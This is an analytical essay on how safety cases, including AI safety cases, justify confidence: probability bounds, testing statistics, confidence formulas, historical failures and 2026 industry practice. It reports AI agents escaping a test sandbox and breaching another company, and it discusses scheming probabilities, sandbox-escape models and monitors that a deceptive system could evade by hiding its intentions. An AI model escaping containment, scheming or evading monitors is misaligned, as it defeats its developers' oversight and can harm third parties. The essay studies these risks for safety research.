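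The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much doubt can build up in this way. He defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. His theorem is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Adams and Levine describe the theorem as elementary, and the reasoning behind it is short:

1. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.
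2. The probability that at least one premise is false is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

If an argument has twelve premises and each is 98 per cent probable, the uncertainties add up to 24 per cent, so the conclusion is at least 76 per cent probable. If the premises are independent, the minimum rises to 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. The theorem doesn't require independence, which makes it useful for safety cases, where one team's mistake can make several premises false at once.

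This is a good reason to put a safety case in deductive form. If the premises only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, nobody can work out a minimum probability for it without knowing how strongly. If the developer says the conclusion is at least 95 per cent probable when the premises are true, the remaining 5 per cent is added to the doubt about the premises, just like the uncertainty of an extra premise.

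The theorem is of little help when the stakes are very high. Suppose the conclusion is that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and the acceptable chance of being wrong is one in a million. For the theorem to guarantee this with twelve premises, their average uncertainty would have to be one in 12 million or less. Nobody could justify such a figure for a premise like "we have found all the hazards".

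Putting the target inside the conclusion only partly solves this. A developer might be 76 per cent confident that the system fails at most once in a million requests. That leaves up to a 24 per cent chance that the failure rate is higher, and the argument puts no limit on how high it could be.

### Three thousand tests

A statistical model can give an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose testers send an AI system 3,000 independent requests and it gives no harmful answers. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000.

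This calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real use. Now suppose that 1 per cent of real use is unlike the tests, perhaps because it is in languages that nobody tested, and that nobody knows anything about how the system behaves there. In the worst case it fails every time, and the limit becomes:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

The table gives the limit for different numbers of tests, all without a failure, and different shares of unfamiliar use.

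| Tests | No unfamiliar use | 0.1% unfamiliar | 1% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

When 1 per cent of use is unfamiliar, most of the doubt is about whether test results carry over to real use, so ten times as many tests of the same kind lower the limit only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. If the developers stay with 3,000 tests but cover more of the languages that people use, reducing the unfamiliar share to 0.1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent.

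The worst case may be too pessimistic, since a system that behaves well in fifty languages probably won't fail every time in the next one. But developers who rely on this need evidence about how far good behaviour in one language carries over to others. If the system can distinguish tests from real use, nearly all real use may be unlike the tests.

A deductivist can turn the calculation into an argument:

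1. In use that resembles the tests, the system fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time.
2. At most 1 per cent of use is unlike the tests.
3. Therefore, the system fails at most 1.1 per cent of the time.

If the first premise is 95 per cent probable and the second is 90 per cent probable, then by Adams's theorem the conclusion is at least 85 per cent probable. (Statistical confidence of 95 per cent is nearly the same as a probability of 95 per cent here if the testers began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, but the two can differ otherwise.) The statistical model supports only the first premise, so the developers have to base the second on what they know about their users.

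### From confidence to failure rates

Tests can achieve more if engineers already have good reason to think a system has no serious faults. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with a simple formula:

chance of failure = chance that the system has a serious fault × chance that a faulty system fails

If engineers are 90 per cent confident that a system has no serious fault, and tests show that a faulty one would fail less than once in 100 uses, the chance of failure on any one use is below one in 1,000. Without the prior confidence, the tests alone would have to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 to support the same conclusion.

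The formula doesn't explain how regulators can accept aircraft, for which the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If engineers had to assume that a faulty aircraft would fail, they would need to be 99.9999999 per cent confident that it had no fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". Their explanation is that an aircraft with no serious faults will never have a catastrophic failure caused by one. So if engineers are 90 per cent confident that a type of aircraft has no such faults, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting through its whole working life without such a failure.

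Safe flights can reduce the remaining 10 per cent of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who made the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. They found that if the prior confidence is above 90 per cent and the aircraft have already completed more than a tenth of the planned flights safely, the chance of completing them all safely is well above 90 per cent. Regulators can therefore accept a small fleet for the first six months and use its record to justify a larger one for the next six.

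AI developers would find this reasoning hard to copy. Few of them could claim to be 90 per cent confident that a chatbot has no serious fault, since they expect attackers to find ways around its safeguards. They also change their systems often, and the safety record of one version may be weak evidence about the safety of the next.

### Adding up a cyber safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried out the arithmetic of Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Their example, which is hypothetical, contains the claim that a company will need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline. Three lower claims support it:

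- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The company updates its safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- It takes the system offline within one day of learning that the system is no longer safe.

The argument also needs four side-claims. One is that the three activities follow each other without delay, and the other three are about the evidence. For example, the evidence for the last claim is a successful practice shutdown, so its side-claim is that the practice was like a real emergency. A reviewer could object that under pressure the company would not follow its own procedure.

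This makes seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues chose example probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three items of evidence. When they added up the doubts, as in Adams's theorem, the total was more than 100 per cent, so the argument guaranteed nothing. When they multiplied the probabilities instead, they got about 20 per cent. To reach 95 per cent by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3 per cent. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and a full safety case would have many more claims.

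They also write that both methods assume the claims are independent, but only multiplication does. This matters because all three claims might depend on the same staff and budget. If each claim is 90 per cent probable, the chance that all three are true is 73 per cent if they are independent. Otherwise, it could be as low as 70 per cent, or as high as 90 per cent if the claims are always true or false together.

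Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, who could revise their answers over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were more accurate than those from the forecasting website Metaculus. The panel then gave a 67 per cent probability to the objection that developers have reasons not to shut down their systems. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, which shows that the method is repeatable. But it is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the same model played every expert.

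### Formulas that give the wrong answer

Bloomfield and Rushby had already noticed how quickly these figures fall. Suppose that every claim rests on three lower claims and a side-claim, and that everything at the bottom of the argument is 99 per cent probable. Multiplying the probabilities gives 96 per cent one level up, 85 per cent at the second, just over half at the third and under 8 per cent at the fourth. A more thorough case, with more claims, can therefore get a lower score. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a figure by hand when a step is especially well justified, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

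Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either adding doubts or multiplying probabilities as a general method. Neither method accounts for why a claim has several subclaims. Some subclaims cover different circumstances. Others address the same danger in different ways, in which case an extra subclaim should increase confidence. Their new method uses different formulas for these cases.

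Testing and a separate analysis of the code may miss the same faults, just as the same trick defeats the two safeguards, and then the second method adds little confidence. The argument has the same logical form whether or not this happens, so someone has to model how the two methods work before choosing a formula. This is an important concession to the modelling view. Adams's theorem is still correct, but the minimum it guarantees is often too low to be useful.

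Other researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposals. Most proposers had supported their formulas with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for variations of the examples that gave implausible answers, and found them for nine of the 12 proposals.

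*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes a problem in which belief in the conclusion can stay high even when everyone knows that a crucial premise is false. Averaging the premises' probabilities has this problem. If an argument has ten premises, nine of them certain and one certainly false, the average is 90 per cent. But if the false premise is that the graders would have recorded any harmful answer, the tests are worthless. Adams's theorem handles this example correctly, because when one premise has an uncertainty of 100 per cent, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is zero.

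Nešić and colleagues therefore calculate only a minimum for belief in a conclusion, and they report that their method gives sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method also avoids the counterexamples. But a formula can pass these checks and still give misleading results for real systems. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such numbers to approve a critical system. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners also had a negative view of these methods, and only one had a positive view.

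### How much a test result should count

A claim can be very probable even though the evidence for it is poor. Suppose developers are already 90 per cent sure that an AI system can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. They give it a test, and it fails. How much this tells them depends on how often a capable system would fail the same test:

| | Poor test | Good test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incapable system fails | 99% | 99% |
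| Chance that a capable system fails | 90% | 5% |
| First chance divided by the second | 1.1 | 19.8 |
| Confidence after the system fails | 91% | 99.4% |

With the poor test, the developers end up 91 per cent confident, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to use confirmation measures, which show how strongly the evidence supports a claim. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, two of these measures are:

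- Keynes's measure: log [P(C given E) / P(C)]
- Good's measure: log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

The first compares confidence before and after the evidence. The second, which comes from codebreaking in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the ratio in the table's third row.

The measures also show why developers should look for different kinds of evidence. After 1,000 successful tests, another success is likely whether the claim is true or false, so it adds little support. Analyzing the code instead could add much more, because it might find a fault that such tests would never reveal.

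Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend a fixed threshold for any of these measures. They prefer assessors to ask the underlying questions in words and experiment with numbers to improve their intuition. They say that confidence as a whole "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". A reviewer should look separately at whether the argument is sound, how well the developers have answered objections, and what doubts remain. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, describes probabilities as a way to find the weak parts of a case and compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

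Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Their example of numbers misleading people is the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates of risk even though engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would perform in the cold.

### A 3 per cent chance of scheming

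The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has applied this kind of reasoning to future AI systems that surpass the best human experts. He thinks companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases for such systems if they build them within four years. One obstacle is that scheming is hard to rule out. Even if the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned systems all looked favourable, he could imagine his estimate of the chance of scheming falling only to about 3 per cent. He thinks results that good are only about 15 per cent likely.

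Greenblatt's example of a strict target is a total risk of 0.25 per cent that a company's AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A 3 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 97. To reach the target, the company needs further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. That evidence would change the odds to 3 to 1,261, a chance of about 0.24 per cent.

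The company might get this evidence from a control argument, based on restrictions and monitoring. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that companies could not reduce the risk tenfold in this way without becoming uncompetitive. These are one person's judgements, and he expects estimates of scheming to depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. Someone whose estimate fell to 1 per cent instead of 3 would need further evidence of only about 4 to 1.

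The evidence for control must also be independent enough of the earlier evidence. If both rely on the assumption that the system can't recognise tests, an error in that assumption could make both misleading, and the company would be wrong to multiply their effects.

Adams's theorem shows why the company can't rely on the premise that the system isn't scheming. That premise leaves 3 per cent of doubt, however certain the others are. The company could instead use the weaker premise that either the system isn't scheming or the company's controls will stop it. This is false only if the system is scheming and the controls fail, so its uncertainty can be much less than 3 per cent. The argument is still deductive, but to estimate that uncertainty the company needs a model of what a scheming system would try and how well the controls would work against it.

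### Can doubt about a model be a premise?

In the example of the 3,000 tests, the developers could be wrong about the share of unfamiliar use or about whether the tests were independent. These would be faults in the model itself, and the 95 per cent confidence doesn't allow for them.

A deductivist can include such doubts as premises. If the developers are 90 per cent sure that at most 1 per cent of use is unlike the tests, that premise adds 10 percentage points to the total doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about "model fidelity" and "completeness" could be ordinary premises, though they prefer to list them as side-claims because they are often the main source of doubt. Engineers who suspect a gap in an argument but can't identify it can even add a claim labelled "something missing here".

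A modeller will ask where the 90 per cent comes from. The statistical model describes how much the results of random tests vary, but it doesn't give the probability that the model itself is wrong. Engineers could estimate that probability from the record of similar models, but there is hardly any such record for frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that something is missing has the same problem. A strict assessor would give it zero confidence, which reduces confidence in the whole case to zero, so their software lets people set a different figure by hand.

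Barrett and colleagues found a similar difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. A company can't foresee these attacks, so it has to monitor for them after release. This also means it can't easily estimate the risk that its monitoring will miss one.

A single probability also leaves out how wrong the model might be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that more than 1 per cent of use is unfamiliar. In that case, the true share could be 2 per cent or 60 per cent if it does exceed 1 per cent. Someone deciding whether to release the system needs to know which is more likely, and what would happen in each case.

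Sometimes nobody thinks of the doubt. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, realised that planes hit in the engines were less likely to come back, so he recommended putting the armour where returning planes had fewer holes. Counting the holes in more returning planes would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer, which was to armour the fuselage.

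A deductivist could reply that the mistake was in an unstated premise, that lost planes had been hit in the same places as those that returned. If someone had written this premise down, others might have questioned it sooner. But to give it a sensible probability, they would have had to think about what happens to a plane with a damaged engine, as Wald did.

Developers can therefore write doubt about a model's structure as the probability of a premise, but for AI systems they will usually have to judge that probability rather than measure it. Writing it down is still useful because it shows how little the other figures may matter. If the premise about unfamiliar use is 90 per cent probable, no number of tests can raise the conclusion's guaranteed probability above 90 per cent.

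## What each view asks of developers and reviewers

The two views also differ over what a developer has to write down and where a reviewer should start reading. Suppose a company trains AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running code and using other programs. It trains them in a sandbox, a part of its computers closed off from everything else, and wants to show that no agent will get into anyone else's computers during training.

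### What the developer hands over

On the deductive view, the company follows the requirements pattern and hands over:

- A list of hazards, with a record of how the engineers looked for them. An agent might get out through a mistake in the network settings, through a service that it has permission to use, or by persuading an employee to run a program for it.
- A requirement for each hazard, traced to the part of the sandbox that meets it and to the tests of that part.
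- Every reasoning step, written out with its side-claims.
- A record of who accepted each piece of evidence. In Rushby's 2010 scheme, a document supports a claim only after reviewers have recorded their judgement that it is adequate.

The reviewer first checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, then looks for the premise with the weakest support. Someone who knows little about sandboxes can start the review, because a hazard without a requirement, or a requirement without a test, is easy to spot in the text.

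On the modelling view, the company hands over:

- A description of where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, calls this the system boundary. A company that draws it too tightly will overlook risks it is responsible for, and one that draws it too widely will have to answer for things it can't control.
- The conditions that the model covers, such as which services the agents may use.
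- The assumptions, with the reasons for them and a note of whether an error would make the risk look too high or too low.
- A sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when the assumptions change.
- The conditions under which the case lapses.

Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, doubts that developers of advanced AI systems can apply such methods yet, because those who try immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. For example, an agent that can start other programs on other computers may not stay inside any boundary its developers draw.

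The sensitivity analysis does much of the work on this view. Suppose the company expects 100 attempts to escape during a training run. The sandbox stops all but one attempt in 1,000, and an automatic monitor stops nine out of ten of the attempts that get past it. The expected number of escapes is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.01 per run. The company then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Expected escapes per run |
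|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.02 |
| The sandbox fails twice as often | 0.02 |
| The monitor misses twice as many | 0.02 |
| Once one agent finds a gap, all later attempts use it | 0.49 |

Doubling any of the numbers doubles the result, but letting the agents share what they learn makes the result about 49 times as large, even though none of the company's original numbers has changed. A reviewer who takes the modelling view therefore starts by looking for assumptions the company did not vary, especially those nobody wrote down as numbers.

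The company might decide that its case lapses if anyone gives the agents a new service, or if the monitor records more than 200 attempts in a run. A deductivist can express the same limits as premises. But a premise can become false without anyone noticing, so the company also needs a measurement and someone to watch it. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expiry date but no such measurement.

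### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

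The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and reported in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary, which calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and about 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire in the part of the aircraft where the fatal fire began, was one of those left unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

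The engineers had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but they had no good reason to believe that they had dealt with it. A reviewer who asked for the evidence on each listed hazard would have found this out without knowing anything about aircraft. This supports the deductivists' insistence on complete steps.

Haddon-Cave's explanation of why nobody did so supports the modellers. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flight. They were using the aircraft's past as a model of its future. It was a poor model because much of that record came from before engineers had added both a hot-air duct and, later, equipment for refuelling in flight. The fire probably started when fuel from refuelling touched hot ducting. The written argument did not correct the false assumption and made it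 look official.

No standard of argument would have helped, because the independent adviser did not read the reports. An experienced practitioner told Rushby he feared that regulators without a strong safety culture would ask about minor details to show their diligence, then accept almost any safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended that engineers write "risk cases" instead of safety cases, and returned to the idea in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a lecture to the nuclear industry. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

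### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, thinks the format itself encourages such failures. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Even honest people can do this, because passed tests fit easily into the argument and odd results look like something to explain away.

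Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Ladkin, who was unconvinced, asked on the System Safety Mailing List in 2014 why the people who approve equipment for civil aircraft, who don't work with safety cases, don't suffer badly from the same bias. In another discussion on the list, one contributor knew of companies that had presented the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors.

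These replies concern assessors, but Leveson's objection applies at least as much to the people who write the case. The replies also rest on personal experience, and assessors who all share a bias would not notice it in each other. But Ladkin's question shows that the critics need to compare safety cases with detailed standards. If engineers who follow a detailed standard also favour evidence of safety, abolishing safety cases won't remove that bias.

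The modelling view does not protect against this bias. A company that hopes to release its AI system can choose assumptions that make the risk look small and limit its sensitivity analysis to assumptions that barely affect the result. The usual remedy on either view is to have someone try to show that the system is unsafe, as the outside reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case did.

### A number with too little doubt

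A company can also hide poor knowledge behind a precise estimate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, another MIT engineer, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

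The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probability estimates were too high or too low, but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in those estimates. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

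We can't tell from one accident whether the estimate was wrong. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total by then, so if the estimate was right, a melted core by that date was unlikely (below 5 per cent) but possible. The Lewis group had shown that nobody could justify such a precise comparison with meteorites.

The group still wanted the commission to make more use of the method. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed greatly to the risk, and both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident. The model was more useful for finding the sources of accidents than for estimating how often they happen. The same may be true of Clymer and colleagues' uplift model for misuse, which relies mostly on expert guesses for its inputs.

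### Do safety cases work?

Nimrod and the Reactor Safety Study show that both kinds of failure happen, but not how often. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) looked for evidence that safety cases improve safety and found very little. The main existing study relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and they regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Safety cases also have credible alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry.

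They think researchers should ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and under what conditions, rather than whether safety cases work. Producing one certainly has some effect. At the least, it uses money and time that engineers could have spent on other safety work. The comparison is hard to make because companies rarely share their safety cases, and no manager will pay for two full safety programmes on the same product just to compare them.

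Habli and colleagues also want theories of how safety cases produce their effects. One possibility is that writing a safety case by hand makes engineers understand their system better. If so, the automation Rushby hopes for might remove part of the benefit, even if the program checks every step correctly. Another possibility, which nobody has compared with the first, is that most of the benefit comes from reviewers who catch mistakes, in which case automation could help by leaving them more time.

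This weakens an argument for using safety cases in AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers adopted safety cases because the method had worked in other safety-critical industries, but this reason disappears if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries use. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, and according to the earlier one, there is little evidence of how well the techniques work even in those industries.

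### AI safety cases in 2026

Feakins and colleagues criticised AI safety cases in March 2026 for concentrating on deployment. They want developers to identify hazards first, then assess, control and monitor the risks, and to build the argument as they go. For example, a company worried that its AI system could help people make biological weapons might change the training data instead of waiting to test the finished system.

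This is close to the deductive view, because each part of the argument addresses a listed hazard. But Feakins and colleagues care more about when the work happens than about whether the steps are valid. A common complaint about safety cases is that engineers produce them only at the end of development. Habli and colleagues dismissed this as false of conventional engineering, but it is largely true of the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues describe.

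In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data for other developers. The reasoning behind such a test can be perfectly valid:

1. The agents can't reach any computer outside the test environment.
2. Agents that can't reach an outside computer can't break into one.
3. Therefore, the agents won't break into anyone else's computers.

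The first premise was false. A modeller would say that the company had represented the environment as a sealed box. That representation may be good enough for agents that can't find small gaps but inadequate for more capable ones, even if the environment hasn't changed. This is a good reason to make a safety case's period of validity depend on the AI system's abilities as well as on changes in the safeguards.

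GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises how little the law required after the incident. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. In California, officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Without such investigations, other developers may not learn which of their own premises are false.

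On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears each time the systems become more capable.

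The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the proposed practices:

- Developers clean the training data and penalise systems that exploit faults in their tasks.
- They track whether a system recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further work.
- They attack their own sandboxes, and every service the system could touch, to find gaps.
- They keep records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor can pause a run automatically.

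The guidelines also cover how people make decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog that they include written dissents, in which staff imagine how the plan could fail, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", which is the completeness problem again. He also wants companies to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A modeller has a further reason to want this, because they can learn more about how often agents try to escape from a hundred blocked attempts than from a single success.

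Most of these guidelines are instructions, with less explanation of why following them would be enough. In that respect they resemble the standards for aircraft software. They would fit the deductive view if OpenAI added the reasoning that leads from the practices to a claim about safety, and the modelling view if it added a model of how the safeguards could fail together. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues had already criticised a proposal to make a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the others.

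OpenAI halted training of its most capable systems after one of them briefly got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in September. It resumed this training on 1 October without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The premise about isolation was therefore still doubtful months after the July breach.

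By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a system needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use and then to public release. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. During training it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and as a system gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the system's own good behaviour and on other controls. At each stage, staff judge whether the protections together are sufficient for what the system can do and reach.

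This account fits the modelling view better than the September guidelines do, because its standard is whether the protections are adequate for a stated use. OpenAI also has its strongest AI systems try to reach the internet and to communicate with agents they should be isolated from. That second test checks the assumption in the last row of the sandbox table. But layers of protection can share a weakness. OpenAI notes that monitors work better when a system writes down its intention to cheat. A system trying to deceive its developers has a reason not to write that down, so if one layer, the system's good behaviour, fails, monitoring is more likely to fail too.

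OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November to assess its safeguards, "complementing our safety cases". Apollo Research will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The systems have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
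4. If a system reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect this.

The claims could serve as premises of a deductive argument, but they don't yet imply that the next system will behave well, or even that the present ones will in a new setting. If claim 4 is false, finding no suspicious reasoning in the records is poor evidence for claims 2 and 3, so a reviewer short of time should examine claim 4 first.

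The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the modelling view than any of these documents. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must develop scenarios for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable systems. It must model the risk with methods at least as good as the state of the art and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must then justify its decision to go ahead, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

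The code lets companies choose the form of the model and give their estimates in words or numbers, so a company could comply with a valid argument, a simulation or both. It must also commit to conditions under which its safety case would lapse, which neither ordinary validity nor a good test score would supply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law. It applies this risk assessment to systems that the company has released and, in some cases, to those in internal use, whereas the agents in the July breach were still being tested.

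### Planting flaws in sound cases

Much of the practical disagreement is about what reviewers notice, which researchers could measure. Rushby suggested such a test in 2010 as a thought experiment. He imagined slightly changing a sound safety case to make it unsound, and asked how confident we can be that a human reviewer would detect the flaw. He noted that the worry was realistic, because William Greenwell and colleagues had found flaws in several real cases.

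Greenwell and colleagues used such flaws and a survey of fallacies in general to list common fallacies in safety arguments. The list is for engineers with no training in logic. Nobody knows how many flaws the real cases contained, so the study can't show what share of them a reviewer finds.

Two separate reviews of the same case would give a rough estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, including four of the first reviewer's ten. If the second reviewer also found about 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 20, and the two reviewers together missed about six. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, as an unlisted hazard usually is. Planting the flaws avoids this problem because the researchers know what is there.

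Nobody seems to have run Rushby's experiment on a large scale with both logical and modelling flaws. It could use a small case about a sandbox, in three versions with the same content. One group of reviewers would get a deductive argument with all its side-claims, another would get a model with its assumptions and a working copy of the calculation, and a third would get ordinary prose. All three would also get the engineers' documents, since nobody can find a missing component without some way to learn that it exists. The researchers would plant six flaws:

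| Logical flaws | Modelling flaws |
|---|---|
| The argument omits the side-claim that the engineers considered the hazards in combination. | The system diagram leaves out a service that the agents can use. |
| "Escape" means reaching the internet in the evidence, but reaching any outside computer in the conclusion. | The calculation treats attempts as independent although the agents share storage. |
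| The premises cover training, but the conclusion also covers use by employees. | The agents in the tests were weaker than those in training. |

The researchers would compare how often each group finds the same flaw, because some flaws are easier to find than others. They would also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every flaw by objecting to every sentence.

Rushby replied to Graydon that people examine a premise more closely once it is stated. If he is right, the group with the deductive version should find more of the modelling flaws too, because they can check explicit side-claims such as "the agents can't share information". If this group finds the logical flaws but misses the shared storage more often than the group with the model does, the tidy argument has distracted reviewers from the system.

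The experiment need not be very large. If one group finds 40 per cent of the modelling flaws and another finds 60 per cent, researchers would need about 95 opportunities to find a flaw in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With three modelling flaws per case, that is 32 reviewers in each group, or somewhat more because a reviewer who finds one flaw is likely to be good at finding others. Habli and colleagues warn that results may depend on the type of system and the setting, so researchers should repeat the experiment with, for example, a medical device and an AI system for public release.

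Planted flaws are also limited to what the people planting them can imagine. The researchers could partly avoid this by using the documents for a system that later failed in a way its engineers had not foreseen, and choosing reviewers who had not heard of the failure. Even then, the experiment would test only how people review a finished case. To find out whether writing a case makes engineers build safer systems, the researchers would have to give several teams the same small design task, ask each to document its work under a different view, and look for faults in what they built.
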